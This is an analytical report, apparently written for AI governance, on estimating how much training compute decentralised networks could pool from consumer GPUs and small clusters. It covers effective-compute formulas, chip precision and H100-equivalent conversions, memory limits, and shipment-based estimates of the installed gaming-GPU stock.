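# Estimating the Computing Power That Could Be Pooled from Consumer GPUs and Small Data Centres

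## What is being estimated, and why does AI governance need it?

Developers train an AI model, such as a chatbot, by having computers process a large body of text or other data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which companies usually house in a few very large data centres. Since about the start of 2024, some start-ups have instead tried using machines lent by separate owners for a single training run, with the machines exchanging data over the ordinary internet. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, put the venture capital invested in these start-ups at about $145 million.

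The size of the model such a network could train depends partly on how much computing power it could gather. Outside the biggest companies' data centres, it could draw on the graphics cards in home computers and the small and medium-sized clusters of chips that smaller organisations run. Nobody has a precise figure for how much computing power a network could pool from either source.

### Chips, operations and training compute

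A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip originally designed to draw images on a screen. Drawing an image means doing the same calculation on many numbers at once, and so does training a neural network, the type of model behind most current AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, trace the start of the current era of AI, around 2010 to 2012, to the first use of GPUs for training. Both consumer and data-centre GPUs can run AI workloads. Consumer GPUs go into home computers, mainly for games. Data-centre GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, cost far more and have faster memory and faster links to neighbouring chips.

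A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s measures speed, as the number of these operations a chip performs each second. A card with a speed of 1e14 FLOP/s (a 1 followed by fourteen zeros) could at best perform about 8.6e18 FLOP in a day. The spelling "FLOPS" is ambiguous, and Kryś and colleagues use it in one place for the speed of a network and in another for the total work in a training run.

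That total is the training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to calculate it. The first starts from the model. For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens (the word fragments in the training data), so a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5e22 FLOP. The second starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the duration of the run and the share of peak speed that the chips reached. A one-billion-parameter model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time comes to 6.5e23 FLOP if the chips ran at half their peak speed. Estimating what a pool of hardware could train requires the hardware method, because the model does not exist yet.

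### Distributed and decentralised training

Kryś and colleagues classify training runs by how many parties contribute the computing power and how many places it is located in. Writers on AI policy often overlook this distinction and treat "distributed" and "decentralised" as synonyms.

| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Centralised (Grok 3, from xAI) | Distributed (GPT-4.5, from OpenAI) |
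| Many parties | Hypothetical, no example | Decentralised (INTELLECT-1, from the start-up Prime Intellect) |

In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several distant sites, mainly because it is hard to find a single site with enough electricity for the largest runs. In decentralised training, a community of contributors supplies the hardware. Kryś and colleagues also require that no central entity coordinates the run, but they concede that no training protocol had fully met this condition by mid-2025, including their own example, INTELLECT-1. For counting computing power, who owns the machines is a more useful test than who coordinates them, because a home computer adds the same amount to a pool whether a company or a peer-to-peer protocol assigns the work.

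The distinction matters because readers easily mistake reassurance about one arrangement for reassurance about the other. Transformer's 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* uses "decentralized" mostly for training across several data centres. The compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say there that the fears are overstated, because only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply enough computing power for a frontier model, even across many sites. That is a good argument about distributed training, but it doesn't cover hardware that belongs to millions of people.

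### Why regulators have relied on concentrated computing power

A government that wants to oversee AI development could try to watch the data, the algorithms, the people or the chips. Sastry and colleagues make the standard case for the chips, and it rests on four properties:

- Large-scale training is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and it sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a grid connection.
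- Chips are excludable. Whoever holds a chip can refuse others the use of it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.
- Computing power is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, and chips have known specifications.
- The supply chain is concentrated. One company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced AI chips, on lithography machines that only ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU designs.

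Legal thresholds that attach duties to a given amount of training compute draw on the same reasoning.

Home computers do not match this description well. A gaming card runs off a household socket, so it does not show up in satellite images or planning files. Its owner can still switch it off, but a regulator would have to reach a very large number of owners. Because manufacturing is concentrated, governments have some control over future sales, but very little over cards that people already own. The cards' specifications are public, but nobody records how many still work or what they are being used for.

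Sastry and colleagues advise policymakers to exclude consumer-scale hardware from compute governance, mainly to protect privacy. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022. But they acknowledge that nothing fundamental rules out training a model on many linked gaming GPUs, and that the loss of performance might not deter a determined actor. In February 2024 they called massively decentralised training technically infeasible. By the end of that year, Prime Intellect had trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on GPUs on different continents, using methods that let machines work for long periods without exchanging data.

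Some developers now explicitly aim to create this challenge for regulators. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) cites the same four properties and presents decentralised training as a direct attack on the bottleneck they create. It argues that networks of smaller actors could train capable models, though this depends largely on whether developers can break training into tasks that suit consumer hardware.

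Expert opinion on technical feasibility has also changed. In the Transformer article, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, said that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (December 2025) concludes that such training is probably feasible at frontier scale, but forecasts that decentralised projects will stay behind the frontier for the rest of the decade because they are unlikely to gather enough computing power. Any reassurance for regulators therefore now depends on how much computing power these projects could gather, rather than on slow connections, and that amount is poorly known. Epoch AI's estimates of how far today's networks could grow range from 30 to 3,000 times.

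A few months earlier, Kryś and colleagues had cited Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins and had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak, as a rough indication of how much computing power a community can assemble. They left a precise estimate of the largest possible decentralised training run to future work, and recommended estimating the computing power that people could pool from consumer GPUs and from data-centre GPUs in "small- to medium-sized clusters". They did not give an upper limit for "medium-sized". A workable limit is about 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips), which would need some 13 megawatts at the power draw above. The slides for their conference talk also list as an open question how small a unit of computing power can be and still be useful for decentralised training. The answer determines which devices to count.

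### Four quantities and the formula that links them

Much of the disagreement about the pool's size comes from people using the same name for different quantities, four of which need separate names.

The installed stock is the combined peak speed of all working devices of a given kind, regardless of who owns them or how they are being used. Epoch AI's total of 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI chips worldwide is an estimate of installed stock, and the article warns that decentralised projects could reach only a fraction of it.

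The pool is the part of the stock that a network can use at a typical moment. It equals the stock × the participation rate (the share of devices whose owners join) × availability (the share of time that a joined device is online and free). The pool can be very much smaller than the stock. Anderson (2011), in *The Limits of Volunteer Computing*, compared the 800,000 computers then working for volunteer science projects with a potential 1.5 billion PCs. That is a participation rate of about 0.05%, and with the average availability of 65% that he reports, roughly one PC in 2,900 was at work at any time. Anderson and Fedak (2006), in *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing*, had already analysed records from over 330,000 machines, including how often each was available and how fast machines joined and left.

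Delivered training compute is the number of operations the pool performs for the training run. It equals pool × utilisation × duration and is measured in FLOP, whereas stock and pool are speeds, measured in FLOP/s. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run uses, and two losses reduce it. First, chips sit idle while they wait for data. In an example from Kryś and colleagues, a machine that computes for 4 seconds and then exchanges results for 60 seconds works only 6.25% of the time, but it works more than 97% of the time if it exchanges results once every 500 steps. Second, chips run below peak speed even when they are busy. Epoch AI assumes 30% of peak even for one of the largest purpose-built data centres, so a machine that is busy 97% of the time may still have a utilisation of 30% or less.

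Effective compute is the training compute that a single well-connected cluster would need to produce a model of the same quality. It equals delivered training compute × training efficiency. Training efficiency is usually below 1 because training makes less progress from the same amount of work when machines seldom exchange updates. Epoch AI uses "effective" differently. Its "effective" FLOP/s for a data centre is the speed after accounting for utilisation, which corresponds to delivered compute.

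Put together, for each type of device:

effective compute = number of devices × peak speed × participation rate × availability × utilisation × duration × training efficiency

The total is the sum of the results for all device types. Each type has to be calculated separately because a ten-year-old gaming card and a university's H100s differ in nearly every factor, and some devices may be too small to take part. If the network grows or shrinks during the run, each period also has to be calculated separately, as the European Commission recommends for ordinary training runs.

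The Commission's hardware formula is a shorter version of this one. It omits participation and availability because a company that trains on its own chips knows how many it is using, which is also why the Commission can expect estimates to fall within 30% of the true figure. It omits training efficiency because the guidelines count operations regardless of how much they improve the model. A decentralised run could therefore reach a legal threshold while producing a weaker model than a centralised run of the same size.

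Omitting factors can change an estimate more than tenfold. Epoch AI multiplies Folding@home's peak of 2.43e18 FLOP/s by 100 days to get a training run of about 2e25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4's. The starting figure describes a pool, because the volunteers had already joined and were online, but the calculation does not allow for utilisation in training or for efficiency. If 2.43e18 were the peak speed of the devices, 30% utilisation would reduce the run to about 6e24 FLOP. A further sixfold loss, which the same article suggests for a network of 10,000 nodes (separately contributed machines or groups of machines), would leave about 1e24 effective FLOP. How much of this correction applies depends on what the Folding@home figure measures. Kryś and colleagues caution that the raw figure does not translate directly to AI, since training is a very different workload, and use it only to indicate rough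 magnitude.

### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose one million identical cards exist, each with a peak speed of 1e14 FLOP/s. Owners of 2% of them join a network, the cards are online 40% of the time, utilisation is 30%, the run lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds) and training efficiency is 0.3.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Installed stock | 1,000,000 × 1e14 FLOP/s | 1e20 FLOP/s |
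| Pool | × 0.02 × 0.4 | 8e17 FLOP/s |
| Delivered training compute | × 0.3 × 8.64 million seconds | about 2.1e24 FLOP |
| Effective compute | × 0.3 | about 6e23 FLOP |

If the whole stock ran at full speed for 100 days, it would perform 8.6e26 FLOP, about 1,400 times the effective compute in the last row. The last row's figure is close to the training compute of the one-billion-parameter model in the Commission's guidelines.

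The same million cards could supply very different amounts of effective compute, depending on how they are used. If 0.2% of owners join, with 20% availability, 15% utilisation and an efficiency of 0.15, effective compute is about 8e21 FLOP, a tenth of what was used to train the Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter model. If 10% join, with 80% availability, 40% utilisation and an efficiency of 0.6, it is about 1.7e25 FLOP, not far below the 2e25 that Sastry and colleagues give for GPT-4. These assumptions change the estimate by a factor of about 2,000, far more than miscounting the cards by half would.

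The factors also affect one another, so an estimator cannot set each one separately and then multiply them. The clearest case is training efficiency, which falls as the number of nodes grows. Epoch AI interprets published experiments with DiLoCo, a method for training with little communication, as showing that going from one node to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute 1.5-fold. It gets the sixfold loss at 10,000 nodes by extending that trend, which it admits is naive. The example has about 8,000 cards online at a time. If each were its own node, an efficiency of 0.3 would be generous. One sixth would be nearer the trend, and would reduce effective compute to about 3.5e23 FLOP. On the same trend, doubling the network's membership would increase effective compute by only about 75%.

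## How can the computing power of unlike devices be added up?

The formula for effective compute multiplies the number of devices by their peak speed, but manufacturers publish many peak speeds for the same chip. In NVIDIA's specifications, the peak speeds of the RTX 4090, its top gaming card of 2022, range from 41.3 trillion to 2,642 trillion operations per second. Anyone adding up gaming cards, Macs and data-centre chips has to choose one speed for each device, and the choice can make the total several times larger or smaller.

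### Why one chip has many peak speeds

A device's peak speed is calculated, not measured. The RTX 4090 has 16,384 general-purpose arithmetic units. Each can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, and the clock runs at up to 2.52 billion cycles per second. The card's peak speed on 32-bit numbers is therefore 16,384 × 2 × 2.52 billion, or 82.6 trillion floating-point operations per second (82.6 TFLOP/s).

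A device's computing power depends on precision, the number of bits used for each number. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory, so a chip can process more of them at once. NVIDIA states that moving from 16 to 8 bits on the RTX 4090 halves the storage needed and doubles the speed. Shorter numbers are also less accurate, because an 8-bit number can take only 256 different values.

The type of arithmetic unit matters even more. Most of the work in training is multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, and since 2017 NVIDIA has built separate units for this, called Tensor Cores. A general-purpose unit calculates one element at a time, whereas a Tensor Core multiplies two small matrices in a single instruction. The RTX 4090 reaches 330 TFLOP/s at 16 bits with its Tensor Cores, four times the speed of its general-purpose units at the same precision. NVIDIA's older GTX gaming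 cards have no Tensor Cores.

Specifications also differ in the precision of the chip's running total. Multiplying matrices means adding up thousands of products, and a 16-bit total can lose the smallest ones to rounding. NVIDIA describes its first Tensor Cores as multiplying 16-bit numbers and keeping the total at 32 bits "for training". On the RTX 4090, keeping a 32-bit total halves the speed to 165 TFLOP/s.

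The halving seems to be a product decision, because NVIDIA's data-centre cards with the same chip don't have it. The RTX 3090 Ti, a gaming card, and the A40, a data-centre card, both use the GA102 chip with 10,752 general-purpose units and 336 Tensor Cores. With 8-bit numbers, the gaming card is slightly faster (320 against 299 trillion operations per second). With 16-bit numbers and a 32-bit total, it reaches 80 TFLOP/s, compared with about 150 for the A40.

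Finally, many advertised speeds assume sparsity, where half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a regular pattern that the chip can skip. This doubles the rated speed. Developers can sometimes prune a finished model to fit the pattern, but ordinary training uses dense matrices, which don't have it.

The RTX 5090, the 4090's successor, shows how much these choices add up to. The headline figure in NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* is 3,352 trillion AI operations per second. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* traces much of the apparent gain over the 4090 to new support for 4-bit numbers, and finds an increase of only 27% when it compares the two cards at 8 bits. The breakdown in HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*, a third-party database, makes it possible to work down from the headline:

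| Assumption | Trillion operations per second |
|---|---|
| 4 bits, sparse | 3,352 |
| 4 bits, dense | 1,676 |
| 8 bits, dense | 838 |
| 16 bits, dense, 16-bit total | 419 |
| 16 bits, dense, 32-bit total | 209.5 |

The speed most relevant to conventional training is a sixteenth of the advertised speed. Even specialist publications mix these figures up. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Reveals Ada Lovelace GPU Secrets* gives the RTX 4090's 16-bit speed as 661 TFLOP/s without noting that this assumes sparsity and a 16-bit total. An estimate based on that figure would put each card's dense speed with a 32-bit total at four times its true value.

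### H100-equivalents and Total Processing Performance

Epoch AI expresses unlike chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that a reference chip is easier to grasp than a total in operations per second, and that the H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The conversion has three steps:

1. Take the chip's peak dense speed at 8 bits, for either decimal numbers (FP8) or whole numbers (INT8).
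2. Divide it by the H100's, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives as 1,979 TFLOP/s.
3. Multiply the ratio by the number of chips.

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents (H100e). For a chip without 8-bit support, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed. Read literally, this rule divides the chip's 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed, so a chip with 500 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and no 8-bit mode would count as 0.25 H100e, even though it does half as much 16-bit work as an H100. That figure is reasonable if everyone trains at 8 bits but too low if they train at 16.

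The US government uses a different measure for export controls, called Total Processing Performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second. The 2 is there because manufacturers count each step as two operations. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. Exporters add up the speeds of all the processing units on a chip, use dense speeds only, and report the highest result if it varies with precision. A chip reaches the rule's main limit of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt below that limit.

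Under the US regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, exporters already add up the TPP of every chip to get the aggregate TPP for each item on a licence application.

TPP multiplies speed by bit length, so a chip whose speed doubles when the bits are halved gets the same score at every precision. The hypothetical chip without an 8-bit mode would score 8,000, about half of the H100's 15,832. For most chips TPP and H100e give the same ranking, and Epoch argues that the choice between them usually doesn't matter, because peak speed tends to double when the bits are halved. This argument is sound for dedicated AI chips, the only kind covered by Epoch's sales data, but it fails for NVIDIA's gaming cards, whose speed quadruples from 16-bit arithmetic with a 32-bit total to 8-bit arithmetic.

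US regulators abandoned an older measure of computer performance because it gave similar scores to systems built from cheap, widely available processors and to custom high-performance computers, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The government considered only the custom machines a serious security concern.

### Six devices compared

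The table below gives peak speeds in TFLOP/s. The 32-bit column is for general-purpose units. The 16-bit and 8-bit columns give dense speeds on matrix units where a chip has them. The 16-bit figures assume that results are added up in 32-bit precision, and the 8-bit figures are in trillions of whole-number operations per second where a chip has no FP8. The A100 and H100 figures come from NVIDIA's data sheets for the 80 GB versions that plug into server boards.

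| Device | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Super | 11.2 | 44.6 | 178 | 8 GB | 496 GB/s | 250 W |
| RTX 4090 | 82.6 | 165 | 661 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | 450 W |
| RTX 5090 | 104.8 | 209.5 | 838 | 32 GB | 1,790 GB/s | 575 W |
| Apple M1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 8 or 16 GB | 68 GB/s | not published |
| A100 | 19.5 | 312 | 624 | 80 GB | 2,039 GB/s | 400 W |
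| H100 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 700 W |

The RTX 2080 Super was near the top of NVIDIA's range in 2019, so a typical card of that age is slower. For the RTX 5090, multiplying the number of units on NVIDIA's page by the clock speed gives 104.9 TFLOP/s, which agrees with HMC Tech's 32-bit figure. Apple gives a single speed for the M1's GPU, so the table repeats it at every precision. The table leaves out the M1's separate Neural Engine, rated at 11 trillion operations per second, because developers mainly use it to run trained models.

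Dividing each device's speed by the H100's speed at the same precision gives the following H100-equivalents. Epoch's definition corresponds to the 8-bit column. The M1's TPP covers only its GPU.

| Device | At 32 bits | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Super | 0.17 | 0.045 | 0.09 | 1,427 |
| RTX 4090 | 1.23 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 5,285 |
| RTX 5090 | 1.56 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 6,704 |
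| Apple M1 | 0.039 | 0.0026 | 0.0013 | 83 |
| A100 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 4,992 |
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15,832 |

An RTX 4090 therefore has more computing power than an H100 at 32 bits but only a sixth as much at 16 bits. NVIDIA designed the gaming card for graphics, which relies heavily on general-purpose 32-bit units, and devoted far more of the H100 to matrix arithmetic. The same million RTX 4090s count as 1.23 million, 330,000 or 170,000 H100e, depending on the column used.

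The choice of precision also affects how large consumer hardware looks next to data centres. In a stock of one million RTX 4090s and 200,000 H100s, the gaming cards supply 86% of the total computing power at 32 bits but 46% at 16 bits. Graphics-card reviews usually quote 32-bit speeds, and adding those up makes home computers appear to dominate.

Dividing a speed at one precision by an H100 speed at another causes even larger errors. Folding@home's peak of 2.43e18 FLOP/s is probably a 32-bit figure, since protein simulation relies mostly on 32-bit arithmetic. If so, it equals the 32-bit speed of about 36,000 H100s, but dividing it by the H100's 8-bit speed gives only 1,200. Neither number is a good estimate of what the volunteers' cards could have contributed to training, because a 32-bit total leaves out the Tensor Cores that some of those cards had.

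TPP does not solve the problem for gaming cards. The RTX 4090 scores higher than the A100, although the A100 is almost twice as fast when multiplying 16-bit numbers and keeping the total in 32 bits. The formula uses the bit length of the numbers being multiplied but not that of the total, so the RTX 4090 gets full credit for speeds it reaches with a 16-bit total.

The right precision depends on how a network would train. Epoch chose 8 bits because it understands that major AI companies now use 8-bit formats for training as well as for running models. That reason is weaker for home computers. The RTX 2080 Super's 8-bit figure, like the A100's, applies only to whole numbers, and training usually needs decimal formats because the values involved vary so widely in size. The newest cards do have FP8, but the advantage may be small. HMC Tech lists the RTX 5090 at 419 TFLOP/s for FP8 with a 32-bit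 total, which is 0.21 H100e, the same as at 16 bits. NVIDIA's 2022 table lists the older RTX 4090 at 661 TFLOP/s for the same operation. That would make it faster than its successor, so at least one of the two figures is doubtful.

Dense 16-bit speed with 32-bit accumulation is the safer basis for adding up computing power for decentralised training. It gives each of the three gaming cards in the table half as many H100e as 8-bit speed does.

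### What a total in FLOP/s leaves out

Two devices with the same arithmetic speed can differ greatly in usefulness. The H200, a later version of the H100, has the same peak speed but 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB. Epoch still counts each as one H100e.

Memory limits the size of the model a device can train. With a common training method, each parameter takes up 16 bytes: 2 for the parameter, 2 for the correction calculated from the latest data, and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages. At that rate, 1.5 billion parameters would fill an RTX 4090's 24 GB, before it stored any intermediate results. The H100 could hold 5 billion and the RTX 2080 Super half a billion. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, would need 160 GB, so no device in the table could train it alone by this method. Developers can get around the limit, but the workarounds slow training or require more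 communication.

The links between chips determine whether several small memories can work as one. Six RTX 4090s match an H100's 16-bit computing speed but draw 2,700 watts instead of 700. Together they have 144 GB of memory, nearly twice as much as the H100. But NVIDIA gave the RTX 4090 no direct link to other cards, so data between two cards in one computer has to travel over the ordinary expansion slot at about 64 GB/s, while H100s in a server exchange data at up to 900 GB/s. Internet connections between homes are slower than the expansion slot.

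Software can prevent a network from using a chip's full speed. Much current training code uses a 16-bit format called BF16, which covers the same range of sizes as 32-bit numbers. NVIDIA's tables show no BF16 support for the RTX 20 series, so a network that included those cards would have to maintain a separate version of its code. Apple's chips need different software again, but they are improving. Apple has added machine-learning hardware to the GPU in its M5 chip and opened it to outside developers. tzakharko's *Investigating the GPU Neural Accelerators on Apple A19/M5* estimates from tests that each core can perform 1,024 16-bit operations per cycle. Ten such cores at 1.5 billion cycles per second would reach about 15 TFLOP/s, which is six times the M1's speed but only 0.016 H100e.

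NVIDIA also calculates its peak speeds at the maximum, or "boost", clock, which a card can hold only if its power supply and cooling allow. The RTX 5090 has a boost clock of 2.41 GHz and a base clock of 2.01 GHz, at which it would lose 17% of its peak speed. Estimators normally cover this and other losses with the utilisation factor, but the factor has to match the precision of the peak speed. For example, applying 30% utilisation to the RTX 4090's 8-bit peak gives 198 TFLOP/s, which is more than the card can do at 100% utilisation if the run uses 16-bit numbers with a 32-bit total.

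### Do these gaps matter less for training?

Epoch AI says that memory, bandwidth and software make its conversion approximate. It says the conversion is most accurate for training, because arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth usually limits training speed. If that is also true of training on home computers, a simple FLOP/s total might be good enough.

On memory bandwidth, Epoch is right. What matters is arithmetic intensity, which SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* defines as the amount of arithmetic a computation does per byte it moves. Suppose a model layer has a grid of n × n parameters and processes b tokens at once. It performs 2bn² operations. At 2 bytes per number, it moves 2n² bytes of parameters and 4bn bytes of inputs and outputs. Dividing gives

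arithmetic intensity = bn / (n + 2b) operations per byte

With n = 4,096, a model that writes a reply one token at a time performs about 1 operation per byte. In training, where the layer can process 2,048 tokens together, the figure is 1,024. An RTX 4090 needs about 164 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy at 16 bits, and an H100 needs about 295. Memory bandwidth would therefore limit either card to less than 1% of its peak when writing a single reply, but would not be the limit in training. Gaming cards are slightly better balanced than the H100 by this test, because they have more bandwidth for each unit of 16-bit speed.

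Epoch AI no longer relies on arithmetic speed alone to measure capacity for running models. *AI chips* describes its new index, which also includes memory and communication between chips. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

The reply doesn't work for memory capacity, which matters more in training. Running a model at 16 bits takes 2 bytes of memory per parameter, compared with 16 for training, so an RTX 4090 that can train a model with 1.5 billion parameters can run one with 12 billion. Connections between machines also matter more in training. A card that holds a whole model can run it without contacting any other machine, whereas machines training one model together have to keep exchanging updates. Epoch made its claim about chips owned by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which install them in large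 groups with fast connections. The claim depends on that setup, which a pool of home computers lacks.

### What a usable count should report

A count of poolable computing power should give speed at a stated precision, preferably dense 16-bit with a 32-bit total, and break the result down by memory per node. A server with eight H100s counts as one node with 640 GB. An invented stock shows the difference this makes:

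| Memory per node | Devices | H100e at 32 bits | H100e at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 1,000,000 RTX 2080 Supers | 167,000 | 45,000 |
| 24 GB | 200,000 RTX 4090s | 247,000 | 33,000 |
| 640 GB | 10,000 H100s in servers of eight | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| All | | 424,000 | 88,000 |

Of the 88,000 H100e, only 43,000 are useful if a training method needs at least 24 GB per node, and only 10,000 if it needs 80 GB. Readers can use this breakdown to apply whatever minimum turns out to be right.

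Adding an 8-bit column would allow comparison with Epoch's totals. Other counts use 16 bits, including *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers large AI clusters. Switching between the two precisions barely changes the H100e count for data-centre chips such as the A100, so the extra column matters mainly for gaming cards.

Regulators have started to ask for similar detail. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), companies seeking case-by-case review of certain chip exports to China must report TPP, memory bandwidth, the bandwidth of links to other chips, memory capacity and peak power, and an independent laboratory must confirm all of these except power. The form would need one change to work for home computers, because it covers only the capacity of memory in the same package as the processor. Gaming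 cards carry theirs in separate chips on the circuit board, so an RTX 4090's entry would be zero.

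## How much computing power do the world's consumer GPUs hold?

The world's working gaming cards and gaming laptops probably hold about 1.2e22 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, or about 12 million H100-equivalents. There is no record of working cards, so estimates can start from either how much buyers spend on GPUs or how many cards manufacturers ship. The main published estimate, from 2023, uses spending. Shipments give a better estimate for 2026 because they can be combined with survey data on which cards people own.

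### Starting from spending

AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) put the combined peak speed of all the world's GPUs and TPUs (Google's own AI chips) at 3.98e21 FLOP/s. The calculation for GPUs had three steps:

1. Estimate worldwide spending on GPUs in each year, using consulting firms' market reports for 2017 to 2022.
2. Multiply each year's spending by the FLOP/s that a dollar bought at the time, using a trend that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted to a dataset of GPUs in 2022.
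3. Multiply by the share of each year's GPUs that still work, and add up the years.

The third step has the least evidence behind it. AI Impacts found little data on how long GPUs last and called its figures highly speculative. Its best guess was that lifespans follow a bell curve with a mean of 6 years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years, based on anecdotal claims that GPUs last 5 years under heavy use and 7 or more under moderate use. The low case used a mean of 3 years, from a study of GPUs in the Titan supercomputer, and the high case assumed that every GPU made since 2010 still worked. AI Impacts also varied its assumptions about spending and prices, which gave a range of 1.41e21 to 7.77e21 FLOP/s.

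The result is now mainly of historical interest. It doesn't separate consumer cards from data-centre chips, so it can't show how much was in people's homes. The market reports are behind paywalls, and AI Impacts could not fully determine what they cover. A sample from one report suggested that its figures include revenue from graphics built into ordinary processors.

The total also adds GPU speeds at 32 bits to TPU speeds at 16 bits. AI Impacts justified this by saying that the two formats cover a similar range of values, but that has no bearing on speed. Mixing the formats has little effect on the total, because TPUs make up less than 1% of it. Using 32-bit speeds for the GPUs matters more, because it leaves out their Tensor Cores. In December 2024, AI Impacts added a note that the figures probably reflect maximum rather than typical performance.

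As a plausibility check, AI Impacts calculated that training Google's PaLM model took about 0.01% of the world's computing capacity over 64 days, but almost any total would have passed this check.

Spending has since become a worse guide to computing power. Peddie (2025), in *Global add-in board market*, valued the 12.0 million graphics cards shipped in the third quarter of 2025 at $8.8 billion, or about $730 each. Memory shortages have pushed up prices since then, so spending can rise while the computing power shipped stays the same.

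### Starting from shipments

The market-research firm Jon Peddie Research estimates how many desktop graphics cards manufacturers ship each quarter. IT之家's *JPR 报告 2026Q3 全球桌面独显出货量* (2026), a Chinese news report on the firm's latest figures, gives 11.2 million for the third quarter of 2026 and 44.8 million for all of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million* (2026) gives 24.3 million for the first half of 2026.

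The data for earlier years are less complete. TechPowerUp (2024) reports 8.7 million cards for the first quarter of 2024 and 9.5 million for the second. A later TechPowerUp article reports 8.1 million for the third quarter, and its year-on-year comparisons imply about 21.4 million for the first nine months of 2023. The table below uses assumptions to fill the remaining gaps.

| Period | Desktop cards shipped | Basis |
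|---|---|---|
| January to September 2026 | 35.5 million | Jon Peddie Research |
| 2025 | 44.8 million | Jon Peddie Research |
| 2024 | 35 million | Three quarters reported, fourth assumed |
| 2023 | 30 million | Three quarters reported, fourth assumed |
| 2016 to 2022 | 40 million a year | Assumed |

Nobody has published or independently checked the arithmetic from here on. It also depends on how many of these cards still work and how fast they are.

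**Survival.** The central case assumes that card lifespans follow AI Impacts' bell curve, with a mean of 6 years. On that assumption, 88% of the cards bought in 2022 still work, but only 43% of those bought in 2020 do.

The low case uses a mean of 4.5 years, which fits Jon Peddie Research's forecasts. Peddie (2026), in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, expects shipments to fall by 2.5% a year and the installed base of cards to be 193 million in 2030. At that rate, manufacturers would ship about 208 million cards in the five years to 2030, so the average card would have to leave the installed base after slightly less than five years. This is weak evidence because the forecasts change a lot. In late 2024, the firm predicted only 119 million cards for 2028 (TechPowerUp, 2024).

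The high case uses a mean of 8 years. AI Impacts' 3-year figure seems too short for home use. NVIDIA launched the GTX 1060 in 2016, and in December 2025 it was still slightly more common among PC gamers than the RTX 5060, which had been on sale for about seven months.

**Speed.** Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, surveys its users' hardware every month. TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 5070 begins 2026 as one of the most popular PC* (2026) lists the 30 most common GPUs in the December 2025 survey, which together account for 54% of the machines. NVIDIA's specifications give each card's number of arithmetic units and its clock speed. For the RTX 30, 40 and 50 series, multiplying the two together and then by 4 gives the dense 16-bit speed with a 32-bit total. The RTX 50 desktop cards on the list work out as follows:

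| Card | Share of Steam machines | Arithmetic units | Clock (GHz) | 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 | 2.28% | 6,144 | 2.51 | 61.7 |
| RTX 5060 | 1.69% | 3,840 | 2.50 | 38.4 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 1.26% | 4,608 | 2.57 | 47.4 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 1.20% | 8,960 | 2.45 | 87.8 |
| RTX 5080 | 1.07% | 10,752 | 2.62 | 112.7 |

Weighted by their shares, these cards average about 65 TFLOP/s, less than a third of the RTX 5090's speed, so an estimate based on each generation's top model would be several times too high. The same calculation gives about 33 TFLOP/s for the RTX 30 series and 49 for the RTX 40 series.

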